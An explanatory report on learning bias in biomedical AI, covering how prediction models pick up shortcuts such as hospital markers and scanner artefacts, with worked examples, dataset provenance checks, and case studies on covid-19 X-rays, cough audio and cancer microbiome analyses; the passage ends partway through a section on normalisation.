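# Learning bias in biomedical AI: how models learn artefacts instead of disease, and how to detect it

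## What learning bias is and how it arises

Learning bias in biomedical artificial intelligence (AI) is a skewed or wrong result that comes from how a model learned from its data rather than from the disease or biology under study. The models are mostly prediction models. They take measurements of a patient, such as an X-ray, a set of blood values or the activity of twenty thousand genes, and return the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop it. Developers supply examples with known answers, and an algorithm searches for a rule that fits them. Sometimes the rule fits for reasons unrelated to medicine. For example, if the scans of sick people came from one machine and those of healthy people from another, the model may learn to tell the machines apart.

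Researchers published at least 731 studies of prediction models for covid-19 alone in the first 12 months of the pandemic, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models. A review of 62 machine-learning papers on covid-19, cited in *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022), found none with potential for clinical use. Regulation and hospital computing explain part of the gap between publication and clinical use, but Cabitza and Jurman (2026) argue in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that much of it comes from poor methods: uncertain answers in the training data, badly chosen measures, and too little testing on independent patients.

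### The term and its neighbours

Han and Liu (2022), in *The challenges of explainable AI in biomedical data science*, used "learning bias" for AI results that are "biased or even totally wrong". They were writing about explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a model reached its result, and argued that an explanation is worth little if the result is an artefact. They attributed learning bias to a method that does not suit the type of data, wrong settings, or unbalanced data, but allowed that "more complicated issues" could also be responsible. They warned that biomedical data scientists may not easily notice the problem.

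They also called it a "learning security problem". This use of "security" goes back to *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* (Han, 2015), a study of classifiers on gene and protein data. In that paper, "efficiency" means high accuracy that carries over to new samples, and "security" means that the classifier recognises every class without favouring one. A classifier that ignores the smaller group of patients can therefore have respectable accuracy but no security.

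The definition "biased or even totally wrong" is loose. It also covers a model that does poorly because the disease leaves little trace in the data, which is not a fault in the learning. A narrower definition, an error that comes from the learning process, is more useful because one can test for it by collecting the data differently or changing the settings and checking whether the result changes while the biology stays the same. Han and Liu also place the artefacts in the AI models, but in many of the best-documented cases the artefact is in the data and an ordinary training procedure picks it up.

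The phrase "learning bias" has two other meanings, which cause confusion. The first comes from machine-learning theory, where it is an old synonym for inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalise from its examples to new cases. Every learner needs such assumptions, for example that risk changes smoothly with age, because data from past patients never fully determine what to predict for a new one. Inductive bias is therefore not a defect in itself, though badly suited assumptions can produce learning bias in the sense used in this report.

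The other meaning concerns fairness. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning*, use "learning bias" for modelling choices that widen the gap in performance between groups, as when developers shrink a model to save memory and it gets worse on rare kinds of cases. Learning bias in Han and Liu's sense can cause this kind of unfairness, but it doesn't always, since a model that has learned a scanner's noise pattern may perform equally badly for all groups. A model can also be unfair without it, because its training data accurately record unequal care. Suresh and Guttag give the example of diseases that doctors diagnose less reliably in some groups, which makes a recorded diagnosis a poor measure of who has the disease.

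A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the answer that holds in one dataset but does not come from the disease. The factor behind it, such as hospital or age, is a confounder. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to use. Many authors use these terms interchangeably, along with "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists them as names for one phenomenon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which is useful because a correlation can exist in the data without the model relying on it. Even if the hospital can be identified from a model's internal representation of an image, that does not prove that the diagnosis depends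 on it.

### How a model learns, and how its developers score it

Each training example consists of an input and a label, the answer attached to it, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the loss as small as possible, where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions averaged over all training examples. For yes-or-no questions, the loss is usually the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model gives a patient a risk *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* when the patient is sick and −ln(1 − *p*) when the patient is healthy. For a sick patient, the penalty is 0.11 if the predicted risk is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%.

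The analyst or a search procedure sets the model's hyperparameters outside this process. These include the size of the model, the speed of the adjustments and the penalty on complicated rules. Developers therefore divide their data. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, 600 of 1,000 records are used for training, 100 for comparing configurations, and 300 are set aside for the final test. When data are scarce, many developers use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Collins and colleagues note that "validation" can mean either the data for tuning or the data for the final evaluation. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a place or period that played no part in building it.

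Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, but people judge the result by other measures. The table uses ten invented patients to define these measures. Its last column shows which patients the model flags as sick if the cut-off is a risk of 50%.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | sick | yes |
| 2 | 80% | sick | yes |
| 3 | 70% | healthy | yes |
| 4 | 60% | sick | yes |
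| 5 | 50% | healthy | yes |
| 6 | 20% | sick | no |
| 7 | 12% | healthy | no |
| 8 | 9% | healthy | no |
| 9 | 6% | healthy | no |
| 10 | 3% | healthy | no |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, 4 of 6, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick, 3 of 5, or 60%; unlike the other two, it depends directly on how common the disease is. All three depend on the cut-off, and 50% is used only to keep the arithmetic simple. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the cut-off should be based on the medical harms of the two kinds of error. For ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians often use 10%, which means accepting up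 to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that finds a cancer.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the sick patient ranks higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

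Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. The ten risks average 40%, and 4 of the 10 patients are sick, so the model is right on average. Among the five flagged patients, the mean risk is 70% and the observed share is 60%, but that difference is not meaningful with so few patients. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the risks. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX. If every predicted risk were divided by 100, hardly any woman would get the surgery she needs, but the AUC would not change.

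### Why minimising the loss produces shortcuts

Suppose a team collects scans from 500 sick and 500 healthy patients at two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 450 of the sick and 50 of the healthy, and hospital B supplies the rest. Every scan carries a trace of the hospital that made it, perhaps a marker in the corner. The scans also show a true sign of the disease, present in 80% of the sick and absent in 80% of the healthy. Among the sick, the sign is equally common at both hospitals, and the same is true among the healthy.

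The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the clue is among the sick than among the healthy. A scan from hospital A has a ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%), and the sign has a ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%). A scan from hospital B has a ratio of 1/9, and a missing sign has a ratio of 1/4. The two groups are equally large, so the odds of disease start at 1 to 1, and multiplying the ratios of a scan's clues gives its odds of disease.

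| Hospital | Sign | Sick | Healthy | Odds of disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | 360 | 10 | 36 | 97% |
| A | absent | 90 | 40 | 9/4 | 69% |
| B | present | 40 | 90 | 4/9 | 31% |
| B | absent | 10 | 360 | 1/36 | 3% |

The model gives a patient from hospital B who shows the sign a risk of 31%, so with a cut-off of 50% it classifies that patient as healthy. It classifies patients from hospital A as sick even without the sign, so the true sign of the disease never changes the classification.

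Yet the model fits its data correctly. Of the 130 patients from hospital B with the sign, 40 (31%) are sick. Log-loss is what Van Calster and colleagues call a proper measure, meaning that the correct probabilities get the best expected score. But "correct" here means correct for the population that supplied the data, including the hospital marker. A model that gives everyone a risk of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Using only the sign lowers this to 0.50, using only the hospital to 0.33, and using both to 0.25. The formula does not distinguish features of the disease from features of the hospital, so training that works as designed will use both and rely more on the stronger one.

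Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a real case of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. The network trained on both sites reached an AUC of 0.931 on new pooled images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two sites separately, and 0.815 at a third site in Indiana. The invented example shows the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.95 on the pooled patients and 0.80 within either hospital.

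The Indiana set held only 39 positive images, so its figure is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885), and Zech and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they drew training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates at the two sites. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on the Indiana data as on its own test data. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose on the pooled test data but not on the Indiana data.

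A model can rely on a shortcut even when the true sign gives the diagnosis with certainty and the hospital adds no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each. One input gave the label exactly, another agreed with the label 90% of the time but on a scale ten times larger, and the remaining 298 were noise. A linear model trained on the log-loss got every training example right. Its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data in which the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

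If one rule separates the two classes without error, many others do too, and this kind of training gradually approaches the one with the smallest weights that still keeps every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary. The model therefore favours the shortcut, which is on a large scale and needs only a small weight. The shortcut fails for about one training example in ten, and the model fits those examples through accidental patterns in the noise, which do not recur in new data. The proof covers linear models and a shortcut on a sufficiently large scale, but Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence in experiments with neural networks. Few diagnoses rest on a perfect sign, so the problem in the two-hospital example is probably more common in medicine.

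Scale matters in Puli's example because it makes a feature easy to pick up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this general property "availability" and reports that models can rely on a more available feature even when another feature predicts the label better. In medical images, the artefact is often easier to see than the disease. A disease may show as a faint change in texture, while a marker or noise pattern looks the same in every image from one device.

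### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal it

The usual safeguard is to hold back some patients at random and test on them. In the two-hospital example, these patients show the same split as the training patients, with nine in ten of the sick from hospital A. On them, the model that uses both clues has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.95, while a model that uses only the true sign has 80% and 0.80. Selecting the model with the better test score therefore selects the biased one. At a site where half of the sick and half of the healthy have the marker, the marker carries no information. The two-clue model drops there to an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.65, while the model that uses only the true sign stays at 80% and 0.80.

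Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the general problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the original task, so testing on data from the same source cannot show which of them a model uses. More data of the same kind do not help either. A hundred thousand patients from hospitals A and B would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading odds.

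Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version with patients in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound that comes back. The data came from 295 people, 153 of them with narrowed leg arteries, scanned on two devices from the same product line. A network identified the device without error, even after the researchers had corrected the visible artefacts, but detecting the disease was much harder (an AUC of about 0.77). The researchers then trained disease models on subsets of these people, setting the strength of the link between device and disease in each subset from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). The two-hospital example has a value of 0.8 on this scale.

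A model trained at 0.5 did well when the link in the test data was equally strong or stronger, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. The AUC of a model trained without the link stayed steady throughout, although its internal representations still contained traces of the device. The bias was already measurable at 0.25, a level that uneven recruitment could easily produce. The two devices were different versions of the product, so the study does not show whether identical machines would cause the same problem.

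*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the data used to choose between models often contain the same correlation as the training data, so the score stays inflated through both model selection and the final test. Varoquaux and Cheplygina conclude that test patients must match the people on whom doctors will use the model, and that a random sample of the training pool usually does not.

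### Three routes to error, and the order of checks

Learning bias can arise in three ways. The first is through spurious correlations, as in the example of the two hospitals. The second is through unbalanced data. With 5 sick patients for every 95 healthy ones, a model that calls everybody healthy is right 95% of the time but misses every sick patient. The third is through tuning errors. A bad setting can leave a model unable to recognise one of the classes, and developers who try many settings against the same test patients will get a score that is partly due to luck. Reusing test patients this way is a form of leakage, in which information reaches the model that it would not have in real use. These causes can also combine. In the pneumonia study, the hospital helped predict the diagnosis because the class imbalance differed between sites.

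A reader deciding whether to trust a published result does best to check for these errors in the order they arise, because each check is useful only if the earlier ones found no problems. Even a perfect separation of training and test patients does not help if all the sick patients came from one hospital. The first check is therefore where the data came from, followed by how they were processed, whether training and test data were kept separate, how balanced the classes are, how the model was tuned, and whether a claimed lead over another model is larger than chance. Only then is it worth examining what the trained model relies on and how well it performs in subgroups of patients. Trials at other hospitals come last because they cost the most and a failure there does not by itself identify which of the earlier steps went wrong.

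## Checking where the data came from and whether the groups are comparable

A reader should be able to find out who the patients in a medical dataset were, when, where and how they were measured, and which clinician or computer program decided who had the disease. Under the TRIPOD+AI guideline, authors should report these details, including the dates of collection, the number and location of the centres, the rules for including patients, and how and when the outcome was assessed. If neither the paper nor the dataset's documentation gives this information, the later checks have little value, because the data may not describe patients at all.

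### The Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets

Kaggle is a website where users upload datasets and build models on them. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and found 125 studies that had used them for clinical prediction models. They checked both datasets against nine TRIPOD+AI items on provenance. Neither dataset met any of them, according to Gibson's employer, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026). The documentation did not show when, where, why or how the data were collected.

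The records also look odd. *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, a report from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, describes thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Some papers named a source for the stroke data, but they contradicted one another. Two named clinics in Bangladesh, while others named clinical volunteers or electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

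None of this proves fabrication. The preprint called both datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*, 2026), but the abstract of the journal version says only that their authenticity cannot be verified. That weaker claim is enough to rule the data out for medical use, because the people who build a model are responsible for showing that their records describe real patients.

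Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of these models were in clinical use anyway, and a medical device patent cited another. Eleven more had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online when The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* appeared. The same article reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

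By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where data come from, that it allows synthetic data, and that the two datasets broke none of its rules. It also said such datasets are meant for benchmarking, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. That is a reasonable position for a repository, but it leaves researchers, reviewers and readers to check the data.

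Many of them relied on one another instead. When Gibson and his co-author Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted that paper. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that a July 2026 preprint defended its use of the stroke dataset by pointing to more than 100 earlier studies, a figure taken from Barnett's own critique. Another 86 review articles cite the models. Wide use of a dataset is no evidence of where the data came from, because each new user may have checked as little as the last.

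### Checks to run on any dataset

The first step is to trace the dataset to whoever collected it. That should be a hospital, a registry or a study with a protocol and ethical approval. If the only source you can find is a username, or if several papers name different origins for the same file, the provenance is unknown.

The next check is to count identical rows and compare the number with what chance would produce. If a table of 5,000 patients contains only ten yes-or-no items, there are 1,024 possible rows, so at least 3,976 patients must repeat an earlier row, and duplicates are not evidence of a problem. If the table instead contains age in years (60 values), body mass index to one decimal place (200 values), blood glucose in whole numbers (150 values) and five yes-or-no items, there are 57.6 million possible rows. The 5,000 patients form about 12.5 million pairs, so if all rows were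 equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs would be about 0.2. Real values cluster, but even a hundredfold increase from clustering would give only about 20 matches. Thousands of matches would mean that someone had copied or generated records, or had entered the same patients repeatedly.

Missing values need a similar comparison. Routine records have gaps because doctors order a test only when they see a reason for it. A complete table is plausible if the study protocol required every measurement from everyone, or if an analyst removed incomplete records or filled the gaps. The documentation should mention whichever of these happened.

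It also helps to open the raw files. Another Kaggle collection, which researchers used to train a stroke detector, supposedly showed 1,024 different patients with drooping faces. Retraction Watch describes repeated pictures of Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney among them. Many of the other images showed real patients who were mislabelled, because they had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not a stroke. Kaggle did not act on Barnett's complaint about data quality and removed the collection only after a dental journal complained about copyright. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that tested models for detecting lies from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, on a dataset of Wolsink's that contained no EEG recordings.

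The last check, for a model meant to predict a disease, is whether the measurements were taken before the diagnosis. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 AI studies, found that 60 of them used one public dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it, and 10 more used other public benchmarks. All 70 studies classified patients by their current state rather than predicting later disease. Any flaw in the 400 cases also affects all 60 studies that used them, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

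A dataset that fails these checks can still be useful for teaching or for comparing algorithms. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its 1,000 records cannot be confirmed as coming from real patients, and treats them as a benchmark for methods. Nobody yet knows how common the problem is, but Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out.

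### Covid-19 X-rays: real patients from separate sources

Genuine records can also mislead if those of the sick and the healthy were collected in different ways. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, X-rays of infected patients were scarce, and many teams combined a new collection of positive images with an older collection of negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset to see what a model would learn from it. They also built a second dataset, which they expected to be safer because its positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain.

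| Dataset | Collection | Used as | Images | Origin | Front-to-back views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ChestX-ray14 | negative | 112,120 | one US hospital | 40% |
| I | GitHub-COVID | positive | 408 | figures in publications, websites | 26% |
| II | PadChest | negative | 96,270 | one hospital in Valencia | 4.7% |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | positive | 1,596 | several hospitals in the same region | 58.1% |

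The last column gives the share of X-rays taken with the beam entering through the chest. Staff use this view mostly for patients too ill to stand for the usual one, in which the beam enters through the back.

DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard neural network on each dataset, then tested it on new images from the same dataset and from the other one. On the other dataset, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the reverse. The networks therefore lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The Valencia data was no safer to train on than the mixture from the internet.

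The team tested two other explanations for the drop. Large networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, but simpler models had the same gap. The images in publications might also show unusually clear cases, so that the two datasets posed different tasks. But the gap remained when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 in it.

They then edited images to find out what the networks were using. X-rays carry a letter that marks the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the collections. When they moved the marker from a positive image to a negative one, the network's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the log-odds scale, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. The opposite swap lowered the output for the positive image from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. Swapping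 random patches of the same size had much less effect.

Positioning also affected the predictions. In the positive images, the shoulders tended to lie at the upper edge, and when the team moved the shoulders of a negative image there, the predicted risk rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Because these figures describe single images, they show that the networks responded to markers and posture, but not how often such features determined a diagnosis.

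DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of covid-19. They reason that about half of it vanished on the other dataset, and that some of the remainder could rest on shortcuts present in both, such as the patient's position. They measured the drop but not how much the shared shortcuts contributed, so their conclusion is plausible but unproven. A good score at another hospital does not rule out a shortcut that exists there too. A second set of techniques, which altered images until they resembled the opposite class, also changed the opacity of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease.

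The problem has to be fixed when the data are collected. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution supply both positive and negative cases. Without this overlap, no later analysis can fully separate the effect of the disease from that of the institution.

### Test 1: predict the label from metadata alone

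Metadata are the recorded facts about how an example came into the dataset. If they predict the label well, a model could have reached its score without recognising the disease.

1. List the facts available for each patient, such as hospital, device, date, view, image size and route of recruitment, and add age and sex.
2. Train a simple model, for example a logistic regression, to predict the label from these facts only. Use the same training and test patients as for the main model.
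3. Compare the two AUCs on the same test patients.

Readers can calculate the AUC of a single yes-or-no fact by hand, often from the table of patient characteristics in the publication. The AUC is (1 + the share of sick patients for whom the fact is true − the share of healthy patients for whom it is true) / 2. In the Valencia dataset, 58.1% of the positive and 4.7% of the negative images were front-to-back views, so the view alone has an AUC of (1 + 0.581 − 0.047) / 2, or 0.77. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861. If one source contains only positive cases and the other only negative ones, the source alone has an AUC of 1, and no score on such data can show that a model recognises disease.

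A high baseline shows that the model could have used a shortcut, but not that it did. A baseline near 0.5 rules out only shortcuts based on the listed facts, and nobody at the time would have listed the style of the letter on the X-ray.

### Test 2: predict the source from the input

Here the question is whether the images or measurements give away where they came from.

1. Take patients with the same label, for example only healthy ones, from every source. Otherwise the disease itself could reveal the source.
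2. Train a model of the same type as the main one to name the source, and test it on new patients.
3. Repeat this after hiding or correcting suspicious features, for instance by cropping the corners or equalising the contrast.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The images included both sick and healthy patients, but a difference in pneumonia rates could not produce such a result by itself. The metal markers that technicians place on patients were especially influential, but cropping them out would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, in a sample of 100 images from the National Institutes of Health, an average of 36 regions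 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Collecting all data at one hospital does not avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with inverted colours. The team noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner was correlated with the diagnosis.

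The sites also labelled images differently. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates may reflect how people and programs assigned labels. A source test cannot detect this, which is another reason to check who assigned them.

Almost any two sites will fail this test, which does no harm if disease is equally common at both, as the photoacoustic study showed. Failure is worrying when the source is not only recognisable but also predicts the label, which is what the first test checks. The same applies to laboratory batches in gene sequencing, where the differences arise during processing.

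*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a narrower version that connects the two steps. It builds detectors for a single technical property, either sharpness or contrast, and checks whether they can tell covid-positive from covid-negative images. They could in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This rules out only sharpness and contrast as shortcuts in those three collections. For a broader search, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that summarises a collection and suggests images for people to inspect.

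### Test 3: match the groups and score again

The first two tests check the data, while matching tests the model on a group of patients in which the suspected confounder no longer predicts the label.

1. Divide the test patients into strata whose members agree on every suspected confounder, for example women aged 40 to 49 with a cough.
2. In each stratum, keep equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and discard the rest.
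3. Score the finished model on the patients who remain, without retraining it, and report the uncertainty.
4. Train a second model on matched patients, to see whether there is anything else to learn.

If too few patients would remain, one can calculate the AUC separately within each level of a single confounder. The separate scores for the two hospitals in the pneumonia study are an example.

In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) applied matching on a large scale. Earlier studies had reported that a phone could detect covid-19 from a recorded cough or voice, and 44 of the 93 papers the team reviewed gave scores above 0.90. The team collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive for the virus by PCR. On a random split, the best network reached an AUC of 0.846.

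The way volunteers were recruited was a reason to doubt the result. Many came from the national testing service, which most people used because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of residents. As a result, the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the participants. It would have been about 0.15 in a random sample of the population with 2% infected.

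The researchers matched test participants on recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no items, including cough, sore throat and shortness of breath. The AUC was 0.619 on the resulting 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. A network trained on matched participants did only slightly better, at 0.635. The drop from 0.846 to 0.619 does not measure the effect of matching alone, because the two scores come from networks with different training sets. But the scores stayed close to 0.62 in a second matched set of people who had joined later, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

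Even the AUC of 0.619 may be too high, because matching removes only recorded confounders. The groups could still differ in where the recordings were made or in unreported symptoms. To check for such differences, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. If the groups had differed only in infection, the AUC should have dropped to 0.5. With a simpler classifier, it fell from 0.60 to 0.55, a possible sign of remaining confounding, though they call these results inconclusive.

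### When the confounder is also linked to the disease

A letter on an X-ray has no connection with covid-19, so an analyst loses nothing of value by removing its influence. But the infection does cause coughing, so matching on cough removes a real sign of the disease while also correcting for the way recruitment exaggerated its link to infection. The matched score therefore measures what the recording adds for people who already know their symptoms, not how well the model would do in the general population.

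Coppock and colleagues estimated that separately. They assembled a test set to resemble the population, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and, in one version, 20% of the uninfected. The audio network had an AUC of 0.733, but a model that used only reported symptoms and personal details such as age reached 0.757, and one that used both reached 0.787. The single question "do you have any symptoms?" has an AUC of 0.725 in this set, by the formula from the first test. The network had apparently learned to recognise from sound what people could have reported, and the recordings added little to those reports.

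Many diseases become more common with age everywhere, so a model that infers age from an image will beat guessing at any hospital. Whether that counts as an error depends on what developers claim the model does. If they present it as an estimate of overall risk, age belongs in it, provided the link between age and disease is as strong among future patients as in the data. If they present it as a detector of disease in the image, it has to outperform age alone, and the relevant score is the one measured on groups matched for age.

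A feature can be consistently linked to a disease and still make a model useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with the diagnosis. A model that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals, but in an emergency department it might miss the patients who need the diagnosis because they haven't been treated yet.

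## Checking that data processing has not written the answer into the data

Before laboratory data reach the model, analysts discard faulty readings, convert counts to a common scale and correct for differences between laboratories. If one of these steps treats two groups of patients differently, it can create a difference between the groups that was not in the samples. Checking where the records came from does not catch this error, because it arises later and can affect genuine data from comparable patients.

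Many of these steps exist to remove batch effects, which are measurable differences between samples caused by where, when or how a laboratory processed them. For example, *The Cancer Microbiome Atlas* (2021) reports that the microbes contaminating tumour samples carried a distinct signature of each sequencing centre. Adjusting the numbers to make samples comparable, called normalisation, is often necessary, but in one prominent case it produced much of the result.

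### Microbial signatures in 32 types of cancer

In 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large US collection of tumour sequencing data, for genetic material from microbes (*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*). They reported a distinctive mixture of bacteria and viruses in 32 of 33 types of cancer, and most of their models were 95 to 100% accurate. They also found microbial signatures in blood, even in patients with early-stage cancer, and proposed a diagnostic test. Other papers cited the study 610 times, and it was key to founding the company Micronoma, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

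In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because many of the models relied on organisms never reported in humans, including some that live only in the ocean or in extreme environments. They re-analysed the data and found two errors, either of which they considered enough to invalidate the conclusions.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

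A sequencing machine reads genetic material in short fragments, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour come from the patient. Poore and colleagues kept the reads that a computer had failed to match to the human genome and compared them with about 60,000 microbial genomes, using a program that looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters of DNA.

The first matching step left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads in each sample in the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues re-examined. The microbial database did not include the human genome, but many of its bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts, some of which contained stretches of human DNA by mistake. Human reads matched these stretches, and the program counted them as bacteria. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the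 contamination often consists of sequences that are repeated many times throughout the human genome, so huge numbers of reads can match even one short stretch in a bacterial genome.

Gihawi and colleagues traced the error in one bladder tumour, for which the original study had reported 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus*. They found only one such read when they used a database of complete genomes that included the human genome. They then compared the leftover reads with *Streptococcus* genomes alone, including draft genomes, and got 1.4 million matches, 98.1% of which also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to that database cut the matches to 10,792. Ge and colleagues later compared the counts for 4,550 samples and found that half of the original values were at least 56 times too high.

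The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They found human sequences in fewer than 1% of the genomes in their database and pointed out that the complete human genome used in the re-analysis did not exist in 2020. Human DNA had still made the counts wrong, but when the team removed all 145 affected genera (groups of related species), their models did about as well. Human DNA was therefore probably not the main reason the models could tell cancers apart.

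### A virus with no reads

Poore and colleagues trained their models on normalised values rather than raw counts. In one of their datasets, the model for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, gave the most weight to *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp. The table shows Gihawi and colleagues' comparison of the virus's values before and after normalisation.

| | Adrenocortical carcinoma | All other samples |
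|---|---|---|
| Samples | 79 | 17,546 |
| Samples with any raw reads of the virus | 0 | 1 |
| Samples with a normalised value of 3.078874655 or less | 71 | 77 |

The 71 cancer samples all had exactly the value 3.078874655. A rule that flags every sample at or below that value has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.6%, which gives an AUC of 0.95 by the previous section's formula for a yes-or-no fact. Yet none of these patients had the virus, and on the raw counts no rule based on it could do better than guessing.

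To test whether this was an isolated accident, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced each zero with its normalised value and ran the original study's code. The models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 matched or beat the published models on AUC. The raw counts held no information, so all of the performance came from the normalisation.

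### How a correction can mark the classes

The normalisation had two parts. The first, voom, adds 0.5 to each count because zero has no logarithm, then divides by the sample's total reads in millions and takes the logarithm to base 2. A count of zero therefore becomes −1 in a sample with one million reads and −3 in a sample with four million.

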